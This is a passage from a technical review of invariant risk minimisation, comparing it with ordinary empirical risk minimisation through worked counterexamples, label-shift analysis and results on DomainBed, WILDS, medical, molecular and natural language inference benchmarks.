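Even if every feature that meets the criterion in training is invariant in all environments, there may be more than one, and Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which IRM chooses the worse one. The label is −1 or +1, and two independent features, X1 and X2, each take the values −1, 0 and 1. X1 takes each value with probability 1/3 in every environment. X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and takes each of the other values with probability 1/3 − θ, where θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3 and differs between environments.

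The mean label given both features is 0.3(X1 + X2) plus a correction that depends on θ. The correction averages to zero at every value of X1 and at every value of X2, so the mean label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone in every environment. Because the correction changes with θ, no invariant predictor can use both features. For almost any two training environments, IRM must select either X1 or X2.

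With half the squared error as the loss, a predictor 0.3·X has a risk of (1 − 0.09·E[X²])/2. The mean of X1² is 2/3 and the mean of X2² is 2/3 − 2θ, so the risks are

- 0.47 for 0.3·X1
- 0.47 + 0.09θ for 0.3·X2.

If θ is negative in all the training environments, X2 has a lower risk than X1 in each of them, so IRM selects X2. At θ = −0.1, the risk of X2 is 0.461. In a new environment with θ = 0.3, X2 is nearly always 0 and its risk rises to 0.497, while the risk of X1 is still 0.47.

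X2's relation to the label never changes in the example, so X2 is not spurious. It is just informative less often in the new environment. The example does not contradict Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem, because their 𝓔_all also includes environments in which X2's relation to the label changes.

The possible harm is limited, though, because a predictor that is truly invariant in all environments has a classifier that is optimal in each, so it never does worse than a constant prediction. Always predicting zero has a loss of 0.5 here, so choosing X2 adds at most 0.03 to the loss.

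### Changing label frequencies

As the unbalanced version of X1 showed, a stable feature that the label causes fails the criterion when label frequencies change. Suppose that a symptom X equals 1 in 80% of ill patients and in 20% of healthy ones at every hospital. If half of a hospital's patients are ill, the probability of illness given the symptom is 0.8. If 90% are ill, it is

0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72/0.74 ≈ 0.973.

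The criterion therefore rejects the symptom.

A spurious feature may meet the criterion. Suppose the first hospital uses a portable scanner for 50% of its patients and the second for 94.4%. At both, 95% of patients scanned with it are ill, against 5% of the others. These rates give the right overall shares of ill patients, 50% and 90%. Because the rates are the same at both hospitals, IRM would accept the type of scanner, and it would reject the symptom. At a third hospital that uses the portable scanner for everyone, the resulting predictor would classify every patient as ill.

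Someone who diagnoses illness exactly when the symptom is present is wrong for 20% of patients, whatever share of them is ill, so the worst case does not justify rejecting the symptom. Much of the theory sets this problem aside. Rosenfeld and colleagues, for example, give the label the same probability in every environment.

Matching the features within each label accepts the symptom but is not sufficient either, as Luo and Ren (2024) explain in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*. They study a labelled source environment and a target environment with few or no labels. They prove that if the label frequencies differ and the feature distributions of the classes are linearly independent, no representation can match across the environments both overall and within each label. Even if the features match within each label, the joint distribution of features and label still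 differs, so a classifier trained on the source may be wrong for the target.

The remedy they analyse matches the features within each label, then reweights the source examples so that the labels have the target's frequencies. For a target in which 90% are ill, each ill patient in a balanced source gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each healthy one a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The probability of illness given the symptom is then 1.44/(1.44 + 0.04), or 0.973, which matches the target. The reweighted classifier labels every patient ill and is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for one that predicts illness only when the symptom is present.

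This requires knowing the label frequencies in the target environment. Unlabelled patients would be enough to estimate them here, because if a share q of patients are ill, the symptom appears in a share 0.2 + 0.6q of all patients. IRM, though, assumes no data from the new environment. Reweighting the training environments to a common label frequency before applying IRM still makes the symptom meet the criterion, but the predicted probabilities are wrong wherever the label frequency differs from the chosen one.

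### When the environment affects the label

Hospitals may also differ in what they count as pneumonia. Two patients with identical X-rays and the same underlying disease can then have different labels, and in general no function of the X-ray makes the label independent of the hospital. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) propose to model the hospital's effect on the label instead of trying to eliminate it. They also aim for good average performance across new environments from the same population as the training ones, rather than good performance in the worst environment.

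Their model adds one random number per environment. For a binary label, the log-odds are

β·f(x) + γ_e,

where f is a neural network shared by all environments and γ_e is a *random intercept*, a shift from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Training fits β, f and σ² together, averaging over the possible values of each γ_e. A new hospital's shift is unknown, so the prediction averages over the whole distribution. This moves the probabilities towards one half but leaves the predicted class as it would be with a shift of zero.

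Slavutsky and Blei express the cost of invariance in terms of information. For any representation Φ,

I(Y; X | Φ(X)) = I(Y; E | Φ(X)) + I(Y; X | E, Φ(X)) − I(Y; E | X).

The left side is the information about the label lost by keeping only the features. The first term on the right is the violation of the criterion, as before. The second is the information about the label that the discarded part of the input would add for someone who already knows the environment. The last term does not depend on the representation. Reducing the first term to zero can therefore increase the total information lost, if doing so discards useful information.

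The two-bit environments behind Colored MNIST show that this trade can be uneven. In the pooled data, the last term is 0.012 bits, and the other terms are as follows.

| Features kept | Label information lost (bits) | Violation of the criterion (bits) | Discarded information, environment known (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.312 |
| X2 | 0.098 | 0.014 | 0.096 |
| X1 and X2 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |

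Keeping only X1 removes a violation of 0.012 bits but loses 0.300 bits of information. The loss outweighs the gain in new environments like the training ones. Keeping only X1 is worthwhile only if the colour may become much less reliable or reverse.

In simulations where the environment shifts the label directly, the random-intercept model came close to the lowest possible average risk, while ERM, IRM and V-REx did much worse as the shift grew. The best prediction in this simulation is a linear function of the inputs, and least squares on pooled data finds it given enough environments, so ERM's higher risk must come from something else, such as the limited data or the way the methods estimate the spread of Y.

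Slavutsky and Blei also built a version of Colored MNIST in which the colour affects the label directly. The effect is positive in the training environments and zero or negative in most test environments. Their model came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment. Their theory does not explain this success, because a random intercept shifts all of an environment's log-odds equally and so cannot represent a reversed colour effect. The reversed environments also do not come from the same population as the training ones.

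They then compared the methods on predicting whether a molecule is active in a given laboratory test. The environments are groups of molecules with the same core structure. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new groups, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Laboratory test | ERM | IRM | CLOvE | V-REx | Random intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 81.0 ± 18.8 | 86.2 ± 7.0 | 88.4 ± 3.1 | 80.6 ± 16.3 | 90.8 ± 0.7 |
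| PCBA-686979 | 79.0 ± 3.6 | 72.1 ± 15.1 | 73.2 ± 9.2 | 72.1 ± 15.8 | 82.8 ± 0.0 |
| PCBA-504332 | 64.9 ± 25.2 | 65.3 ± 18.6 | 72.8 ± 21.9 | 66.3 ± 23.1 | 86.6 ± 0.0 |
| PCBA-686978 | 65.4 ± 20.4 | 72.7 ± 3.0 | 72.5 ± 4.5 | 69.3 ± 7.9 | 77.1 ± 0.2 |

The random-intercept model has the highest accuracy in every row, but its standard deviations of zero suggest that, in two of the four tests, it gave every molecule the more common label. If so, 82.8% of the molecules in the second row have that label, and giving every molecule a 17.2% probability of having the other label would give a mean squared error of 0.142, slightly below the model's reported 0.149. The model may therefore have done better than the other methods by avoiding their overconfident mistakes, without learning much about the molecules.

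### Partial invariance

Sometimes the environment changes the effect of a real cause. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, extend Example 1 with such a variable:

- Y ← X1 + c·X2 + noise
- X3 ← Y + noise with variance 1

The sign c is +1 in some environments and −1 in others. X1, X2 and the noise in Y all have variance σ², which also differs between environments. IRM keeps only X1, which gives a squared error of 2σ². It correctly discards X3, an effect of Y, but also discards X2, a cause of Y.

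Partial invariance divides the training environments into groups and applies IRM within each group. If the environments are grouped by the sign of c, X2 is invariant within each group, but X3 still is not. The squared error falls to σ². But using the wrong group's predictor in a new environment gives an error of 5σ². Grouping therefore lowers the average error only if the choice of group is right more than 75% of the time.

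The number of ways to divide environments into groups grows exponentially with the number of environments, so Choraria and colleagues must rely on additional information to form the groups, such as the date or the community the data came from. They prove a guarantee for when this information identifies environments similar to a chosen reference. Suppose there are 20 causes, similar environments differ from the reference in at most two effects, and the effect of interest has fewer than half as many possible values as any other varying effect. Under some further assumptions, the method recovers the effect of interest with a probability of at least 75% from a group of five environments, and at least 56% from a group of ten. The guarantee weakens as the group grows because every environment in it must share the effect. Choraria and colleagues also concede that ERM would probably do better than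 either form of IRM in this setting, where every input is a cause of the label.

### The worst case and the average

Both proposals give up the goal of IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that they want a predictor that still works after an arbitrary change, not one that minimises the average risk over environments, which ERM already does. By that standard, it is correct to discard X2 in the example with the changing sign. If c is unknown, a weight b on X2 gives an error of up to ((1 + |b|)² + 1)σ², and this maximum is lowest at b = 0.

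The defence is weaker when the environment affects the label directly. If hospitals could shift the label by any amount, every predictor would have unlimited worst-case risk, so worst-case risk could not be used to tell a good predictor from a bad one. It is useful only if the shift is limited.

Choosing between the two goals requires judging how often the spurious relation will fail. In one of Li's examples, the invariant feature is wrong 22.5% of the time in every environment, while the spurious feature is wrong 10% of the time in training, so ordinary training relies on the spurious feature. The resulting error rate is 15% in a new environment where the spurious correlation is slightly weaker and 65% in one where it is reversed. If all new environments are of these two kinds, the spurious feature has the lower average error as long as the correlation is reversed in fewer than 15% of them.

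## Results on image, medical and other real-world benchmarks

IRM has rarely done better than ERM on datasets that were not designed to test invariance, and it has sometimes done much worse. These results are hard to interpret, because removing spurious features cannot help much on a benchmark where they do little harm.

### DomainBed

*Domain generalisation* is the task of learning from several environments in order to predict in a new one. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for it, using different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to invent IRM, compared fourteen methods under the same conditions.

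The DomainBed test suite contains seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Rotated MNIST (digits rotated by six different angles), Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles of picture), Terra Incognita (wildlife-camera photographs from the collection that Beery and colleagues used) and DomainNet (a large set of pictures in six styles). Each environment in a dataset is used in turn for testing, while the others supply the training data.

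Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times. ERM got as many trials as the other methods, unlike in the 2019 Colored MNIST experiment. Except on the MNIST datasets, they started training from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet.

They then chose among the 20 combinations in three ways:

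- **Training-environment validation.** Set aside 20% of the data from each training environment and choose the network with the highest accuracy on it.
- **Leave-one-environment-out.** Train without one of the training environments, measure the accuracy there, and average over all the choices of that environment. Then retrain with the best settings on all the training environments.
- **Test-environment validation.** Choose the network with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. A user could not do this, so it serves only as a reference.

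The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the test environments.

| Dataset | ERM, training validation | IRM, training validation | ERM, leave-one-out | IRM, leave-one-out | ERM, test validation | IRM, test validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 57.8 | 67.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
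| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 63.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 41.4 | 41.2 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 33.5 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 66.9 |

IRM's average accuracy is 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points below ERM's. With training-environment validation, most of that gap comes from DomainNet. Over the other six datasets, the averages are almost equal, at 70.9% for ERM and 70.6% for IRM.

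No other method did significantly better than ERM either. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that none beat it by more than one point, but in their own results CORAL was 1.8 points ahead with leave-one-environment-out. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across environments. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, a 2026 benchmark study, attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

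Small differences on DomainBed are weak evidence, for two reasons. Many of the methods turn into ERM when their penalty weight is close to zero, so a search over settings can produce a tie with ERM even if the penalty is harmful at larger weights. The results also changed between versions of the study. In the first version, from 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported averages of 69.2% for IRM and 68.9% for ERM with test-environment validation. IRM's average fell by 2.3 points in the published version, mainly because of lower results on DomainNet, Office-Home and Colored MNIST.

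### Choosing a model without test data

Validation data ordinarily come from the same distribution as the test data, so a network that does well on one should do well on the other. Domain generalisation has no such data, so choosing a network's settings requires an assumption about the new environment. Training-environment validation assumes that the new environment resembles the training ones, while leave-one-environment-out validation assumes that all the environments come from one population. Neither assumption suits invariant risk minimisation, which is meant for correlations that may reverse in a new environment.

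On Colored MNIST, IRM's accuracy depends heavily on which data are used for validation. It is 67.7% with test-environment validation but only 52.0% with training-environment validation, although both rules choose from the same 20 training runs. The search had therefore found networks that relied less on colour, but training-environment validation did not select them. Relying on colour raises accuracy when colour has its usual association with the label, so validation under those conditions favours networks that do so.

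Holding out a training environment does not solve the problem. Colored MNIST has only two training environments in each trial, so holding one out leaves a single environment, in which every representation satisfies IRM's constraint. Colour also still predicts the label well in the held-out environment if both training environments have the usual association between colour and label.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. IRM was published without a rule for this. Wald and colleagues' calibration score could serve as one, but the evidence for it comes from Colored MNIST.

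IRM performs worse than ERM on all six other datasets even with test-environment validation, so poor model selection does not explain its results there.

### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets from practical applications, such as finding tumours and mapping poverty. It includes only datasets on which ERM does much worse when the environment changes. It also includes validation data from environments that are in neither the training set nor the test set. For example, the training, validation and test photographs of wildlife come from different cameras.

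The table covers the six image and molecule datasets on which IRM was tested. The "no shift" column gives ERM's score when the test environments also appear in its training data. Standard deviations are over repeated runs, and higher scores are better.

| Task | What changes | Number of environments | ERM, no shift | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species (F1 score, averaged over species) | Camera | 323 | 47.0 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 |
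| Tumours in tissue slides (accuracy) | Hospital | 5 | 93.2 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
| Genetic changes in cell images (accuracy) | Experimental batch | 51 | 39.8 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 1.1 |
| Activity of molecules (average precision) | Core structure | 120,084 | 34.4 | 27.2 ± 0.3 | 15.6 ± 0.3 |
| Land use from satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | Year and region | 80 | 48.6 | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
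| Wealth from satellite images (correlation, worse of urban and rural) | Country, urban or rural | 46 | 0.60 | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |

IRM scored below ERM on two of the three text and code datasets and on all six others. It scored higher only on a collection of online comments, and Koh and colleagues attribute that gain to their code's oversampling of a minority group.

On the tumour benchmark, IRM scored six points lower than ERM, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence against IRM. On the camera, cell and molecule benchmarks, IRM scored 43% to 73% lower than ERM, a difference far larger than that variation.

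Koh and colleagues could tune the penalty weight on validation data from new environments, which DomainBed's first rule does not allow, yet IRM still did worse than ERM. IRM with a penalty weight of zero is ERM, so a search that included very small weights should have found settings about as good as ERM. The largest gaps therefore probably arose because the search covered only weights that were too large for those datasets. This counts against IRM as a practical tool, since users would also have to choose a weight, but it does not show that every degree of invariance is harmful.

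### Linear tests and the number of environments

If IRM does badly on photographs because they are complicated, it should do better on small linear problems with a known invariant feature. Aubin and colleagues designed three such problems, each with five invariant and five spurious features:

- Example 1 is the ten-dimensional regression with causes and effects.
- Example 2 imitates the cows and camels. The animal's features determine the label but are 100 times weaker than the background's, and the usual background accompanies between 95% and 99% of the animals.
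- Example 3 has invariant features that separate the two classes by a small margin. The spurious features usually separate them by a much larger one, but in a different direction in each environment.

Each method was tried with 20 random settings, one of which was selected by validation error in the training environments, and the whole process was repeated 50 times. The test data break the link between the spurious features and the label. The table shows results averaged over the three environments. Its last column shows ERM trained on data in which that link is already broken.

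| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | ERM without spurious correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| Example 2 (% wrong) | 42 | 45 | 0 |
| Example 3 (% wrong) | 48 | 49 | 0 |

On Example 1, IRMv1 removes about three quarters of the avoidable error, whether or not the inputs are rotated. On the other two problems, it does about as badly as guessing.

IRMv1 fails on Example 3 because there are too few environments. When Aubin and colleagues added more, it came close to the best possible result at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features. This agrees with the threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues derived for a similar model. Adding environments did not help on Example 2, where ERM still performed better.

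A shortage of environments could also limit IRM's performance on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, which have only three training environments in each trial. Some WILDS datasets have many more, so they provide a partial check. Their results are evidence against this explanation, because IRM's three largest performance losses were on the datasets with 51, 323 and 120,084 environments.

If the total number of examples stays the same, more environments also mean fewer examples in each. The molecule data averages fewer than four molecules per core structure, so the gradient for each structure is mostly noise. The penalty weight should be smaller when each environment has fewer examples, so IRM would probably need a very small weight for the molecules. This explanation fits the cell images less well, since they average about 2,500 per batch and IRM did worst on them.

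### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

IRM remains a common baseline. For example, *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) compares it with other methods for changing environments. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) provides the most recent direct comparison of IRM with ERM on a standard image benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent on PACS, with each style in turn as the test environment. Fishr, a method related to IRM, penalises differences in gradient variance between environments. GMoE is a mixture-of-experts network, which sends different parts of an input to different subnetworks.

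| Test environment | ERM | IRM | Fishr | GMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 86.2 | 83.0 | 87.4 | 89.9 |
| Cartoons | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.4 | 83.7 |
| Photographs | 95.9 | 95.8 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| Sketches | 77.1 | 71.1 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| Average | 83.8 | 81.1 | 85.5 | 87.3 |

IRM's average is 2.7 points below ERM's, a slightly larger gap than in DomainBed. Most of the gap comes from the sketches. Fishr beats ERM by 1.7 points, which suggests that comparing gradients across environments can help on these data, even if the IRMv1 penalty does not.

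Neither IRM nor ERM consistently did better in the other recent comparisons, by Yoshida and Slavakis on PACS and VLCS and by Slavutsky and Blei on molecules.

### When the image settles the label

One explanation for the lack of gain is that in most image datasets, labels depend on the image in the same way in every environment. In the 2020 version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that, outside Colored MNIST, the environments in DomainBed change which images occur but probably not how an image relates to its true label. For example, a drawing of a dog is labelled as a dog in every environment. The invariant features are then fully informative, and the IRM criterion gives no reason to prefer a predictor other than ERM's.

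The linear tests support this explanation. The problem on which additional environments did not help IRMv1 was Example 2, where the animal's features determine the label.

The evidence from photographs is less direct. *NICO++* (2023) measures covariate shift and *concept shift* (a change in the relation between image and label) in existing benchmarks. It presents its own dataset as better than the others because it has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift. The design is sensible for testing whether a network recognises unfamiliar pictures, but it gives IRM little opportunity to help.

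The penalty itself must explain the loss of half the score, since fully informative features would explain only a tie. The penalty can make training harder or shrink useful features along with spurious ones.

### Correlations that do not reverse

Even if a dataset contains spurious features, relying on them is harmful only if they become sufficiently unreliable in the test environment. The two-bit environments make the condition exact. Suppose that a network follows the colour on a randomly chosen share q of the images and the digit on the rest. In the pooled training data, its accuracy is

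0.75 + 0.10q.

In a test environment where the colour is wrong with probability β, its accuracy is

0.75 + (0.25 − β)q.

| Share of images on which the network follows the colour | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy, β = 0.2 (%) | Test accuracy, β = 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 77.5 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 85 | 80 | 10 |

With β = 0.2, the colour is less reliable than in the pooled training data, but the networks that use it most still do best. Relying on the colour hurts test accuracy only when β exceeds 0.25, the digit's error rate. Below that, a researcher comparing networks would find that test accuracy rises with training accuracy, and might conclude that spurious correlations are harmless.

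When researchers plot test accuracy against training-environment accuracy on real benchmarks, the points often lie close to a rising line, a pattern they call *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a change of environment reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. They examine leading benchmarks, including datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and find that most still have the rising line. They call such benchmarks misspecified, meaning that the benchmarks do not test what researchers use them to test.

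If they are right, ERM's lead on most of these datasets is not evidence that it copes with spurious correlations. It is not evidence for IRM either, since both methods might fail on a better benchmark.

Accuracy may fall sharply, as it did by 23 points on tumour slides, even when a model relies on invariant features, because the new hospital's slides may look different from the training slides and those features may be harder to recognise.

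*Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism based on how the datasets were built. Apart from Colored MNIST, no DomainBed dataset has an explicit spurious correlation between environment and label. The mix of labels in the WILDS satellite images varies by region, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes *diversity shift*, where new kinds of image appear, from *correlation shift*, where the relation between a feature and the label changes. It notes that most research has used datasets dominated by diversity shift.

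The missing kind of change does occur in medicine. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest images. Many of the patients already had a chest tube as treatment, and the network learned to look for the tube. It would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Averages can also hide harmful correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of images on which models with higher training-environment accuracy do worse. They found such groups, some containing more than half of the test set. The images within a group share a recognisable theme, which suggests that the search did not just pick out images that are hard by chance. The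 result complicates the charge that the benchmarks are misspecified, because some do contain harmful correlations that average accuracy conceals.

Averaging over datasets can also hide large differences between IRM and ERM. With test-environment validation on DomainBed, IRM is 9.9 points ahead of ERM on Colored MNIST and 13.3 points behind on DomainNet, but the average difference is 1.8 points.

The most direct test is to add a correlation to real data and then reverse it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports such experiments on clinical data. Domain generalisation methods did significantly better than ERM only when the added correlation was extreme. In that case, ERM relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance after the reversal. But the domain generalisation methods still did poorly compared with a model trained on the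 same data without the added correlation.

There is good evidence that standard benchmarks understate the value of methods like IRM, and that better benchmarks alone would not make these methods work well. In the same experiments, a model trained on data from the test environment was extremely accurate there, but only because it had learned the reversed correlation. High accuracy in a single test environment is therefore not evidence of invariance.

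### Strong pretrained features

A network that starts with good features may be less likely to learn spurious ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy on the five non-MNIST datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%. The best domain generalisation method, CORAL, added only 1.3 points to that. They suspect that a pretrained network's accuracy in new environments depends mainly on its original accuracy on ImageNet.

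Newer networks are trained on far more images, often including the styles that the benchmarks use as test environments. CLIP, which was trained to match images from the web with their captions, classifies many of the standard test images correctly without further training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also finds that the environments within each benchmark are not well separated, and concludes that the benchmarks are too easy for models of this size, possibly because the test images were in the pretraining data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* addresses this concern with two large training sets that exclude the styles of the corresponding test sets.

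Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, examined whether newer methods improve on pretraining or merely benefit from it. They found that success depends on how well the pretrained model already matches the images to their class labels. Where the match was poor, every method they tested performed poorly. This is strong evidence that pretraining drives benchmark scores, but it does not explain why IRM does worse than ERM, since both normally start from the same pretrained network.

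Separating the two effects would require comparing IRM with ERM on the same data, with and without pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends a similar approach. Its new leaderboards use networks trained from scratch or pretrained without labels, and several test environments at once.

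## Use with text classifiers and language models

Most tests of IRM use images, and researchers usually have to use the environments an image collection already has, whereas text is easier to manipulate. An environment can be a corpus, such as book reviews or tweets, but IRM had little advantage on the ready-made corpora in WILDS. Researchers can also build environments by inserting a word that goes with a particular label, or by resampling a dataset until a known shortcut is as strong as they want. For a language model, each wording of a request can be a separate environment.

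### Natural language inference

*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRM on natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Datasets for this task contain well-known shortcuts. Hypotheses with a negation often contradict the premise, so a model can guess the label without reading the premise (*hypothesis bias*). A premise also often implies a hypothesis that repeats its words (*overlap bias*).

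The experiments began with an artificial version of the task, similar to Colored MNIST. Each example was a pair of one-letter sentences, and the label depended on whether the two letters matched, though 25% of the training labels were wrong. An added letter agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% of the time in the other, and never in the test data. IRM classified every test example correctly, while ERM classified them all incorrectly.

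Dranker and colleagues then added artificial marker words to SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Marker right 80% of the time | 33% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
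| IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| ERM on data without markers | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |

When the marker was always wrong, IRM recovered 4.3 of the 9.8 points that ERM lost. ERM lost little because the sentences predict the label better than the marker does. A model that ignores the marker is right about 90% of the time, while one that follows it is right 80% of the time in training.

The researchers could not directly set the strength of the natural shortcuts, so they trained a separate model on only the shortcut, for instance only the hypothesis. They called an example aligned if this model was confident and right about it, and misaligned if the model was confident and wrong. They then sampled two environments, one in which 70% of the examples with the shortcut were aligned and one in which 90% were. The table gives accuracy for hypothesis bias and F1 score for overlap bias, with standard deviations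 over five runs.

| Test examples | Hypothesis bias, ERM | Hypothesis bias, IRM | Overlap bias, ERM | Overlap bias, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 91.4 ± 2.9 | 96.7 ± 0.3 | 95.4 ± 1.1 |
| No shortcut | 84.5 ± 0.6 | 82.6 ± 1.3 | 85.2 ± 0.7 | 83.8 ± 0.5 |
| Misaligned | 62.6 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 2.3 | 62.7 ± 2.0 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

IRM's gains on misaligned examples are about as large as the variation between runs. With hypothesis bias, IRM was 2.5 points more accurate than ERM on these examples and 6.0 points less accurate on aligned ones. Its average accuracy on examples with the shortcut is therefore higher than ERM's only if more than about 70% of them are misaligned. IRM did no better than ERM on two test sets that other researchers built to expose shortcuts. Dranker and colleagues suspect that the shortcuts in those test sets differ from the ones they varied between training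 environments.

They also varied three properties of the training data one at a time:

- **Prevalence.** IRM improved as more of the examples contained the shortcut, probably because more examples then revealed that it was unstable.
- **Strength.** As the shortcut became more reliable in training, ERM got worse on misaligned examples. IRM held roughly steady with the artificial markers and usually declined less than ERM with the natural shortcuts.
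- **Amount of data.** With natural shortcuts and little data, ERM did better. For overlap bias, IRM overtook it only at the largest size, about 150,000 examples.

Controlling prevalence and strength required smaller training sets, and some IRM runs on these sets collapsed to near-chance accuracy. This looks like the trap near zero in the IRMv1 penalty. These failures are easy to detect because training accuracy is also near chance.

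### Inserted words, gender and actors' names

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, report much larger gains. They also used IRMv1, but kept the language network (DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT) fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 output features, so ERM and IRM adjusted the same weights. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covered, and whether a plot summary described a thriller or a romance.

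For each task, they created three kinds of shortcut:

- **Caused by the label.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test.
- **Confounded.** A hidden variable changed some of the labels and also determined the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% or 10% of the time in training and always at test.
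- **Selected.** They inserted nothing but chose texts so that an existing property, such as length, fitted the label in 70% or 90% of training examples and in none of the test examples.

The table shows test accuracy in per cent, ERM first and IRM second.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Confounded | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
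| Selected | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, but scored 2 to 12 points lower when the shortcut behaved as in training. It also helped when the two training environments differed only slightly, and usually helped more as the difference grew. But Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 by its accuracy in the reversed environment, which a user could not do. Their search over λ also conflicts with the middle row of the table, because in the search ERM beat IRM on the confounded shortcut at every λ and on every dataset. On news topics with 20% label noise, for instance, ERM scored 81.4% and IRM 77.0% at λ = 100. The gains on confounded shortcuts are therefore uncertain.

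The same search helps explain why Dranker and colleagues found much less. Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in the label-caused case, so the text predicts the label less reliably than the inserted word does. The next table gives test accuracy on news topics for this shortcut at different levels of label noise.

| Training labels flipped | ERM | IRM, λ = 50 | λ = 75 | λ = 100 | λ = 125 |
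|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7 | 79.8 | 80.9 | 73.3 | 67.7 |
| 10% | 64.5 | 75.9 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 76.8 |
| 20% | 41.0 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 77.1 |
| 25% | 30.9 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 80.5 | 80.3 |

Without label noise, IRM did not meaningfully improve on ERM, and the larger penalties made results worse. On the other two datasets, IRM did improve on ERM without label noise, but by less than with it. The benefit of IRM therefore depends heavily on how well the shortcut predicts the label compared with the rest of the text.

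Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a natural correlation, between gender and profession in about 400,000 short biographies. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, and resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the usual gender for their profession. In the test set, everyone had the less usual gender. With λ = 1,000 and a quarter of the training labels flipped, mean accuracy over ten pairs was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM. The average gain was 44 points for similar professions and 27 for dissimilar ones, where the text gives better clues to the profession. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM scored 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

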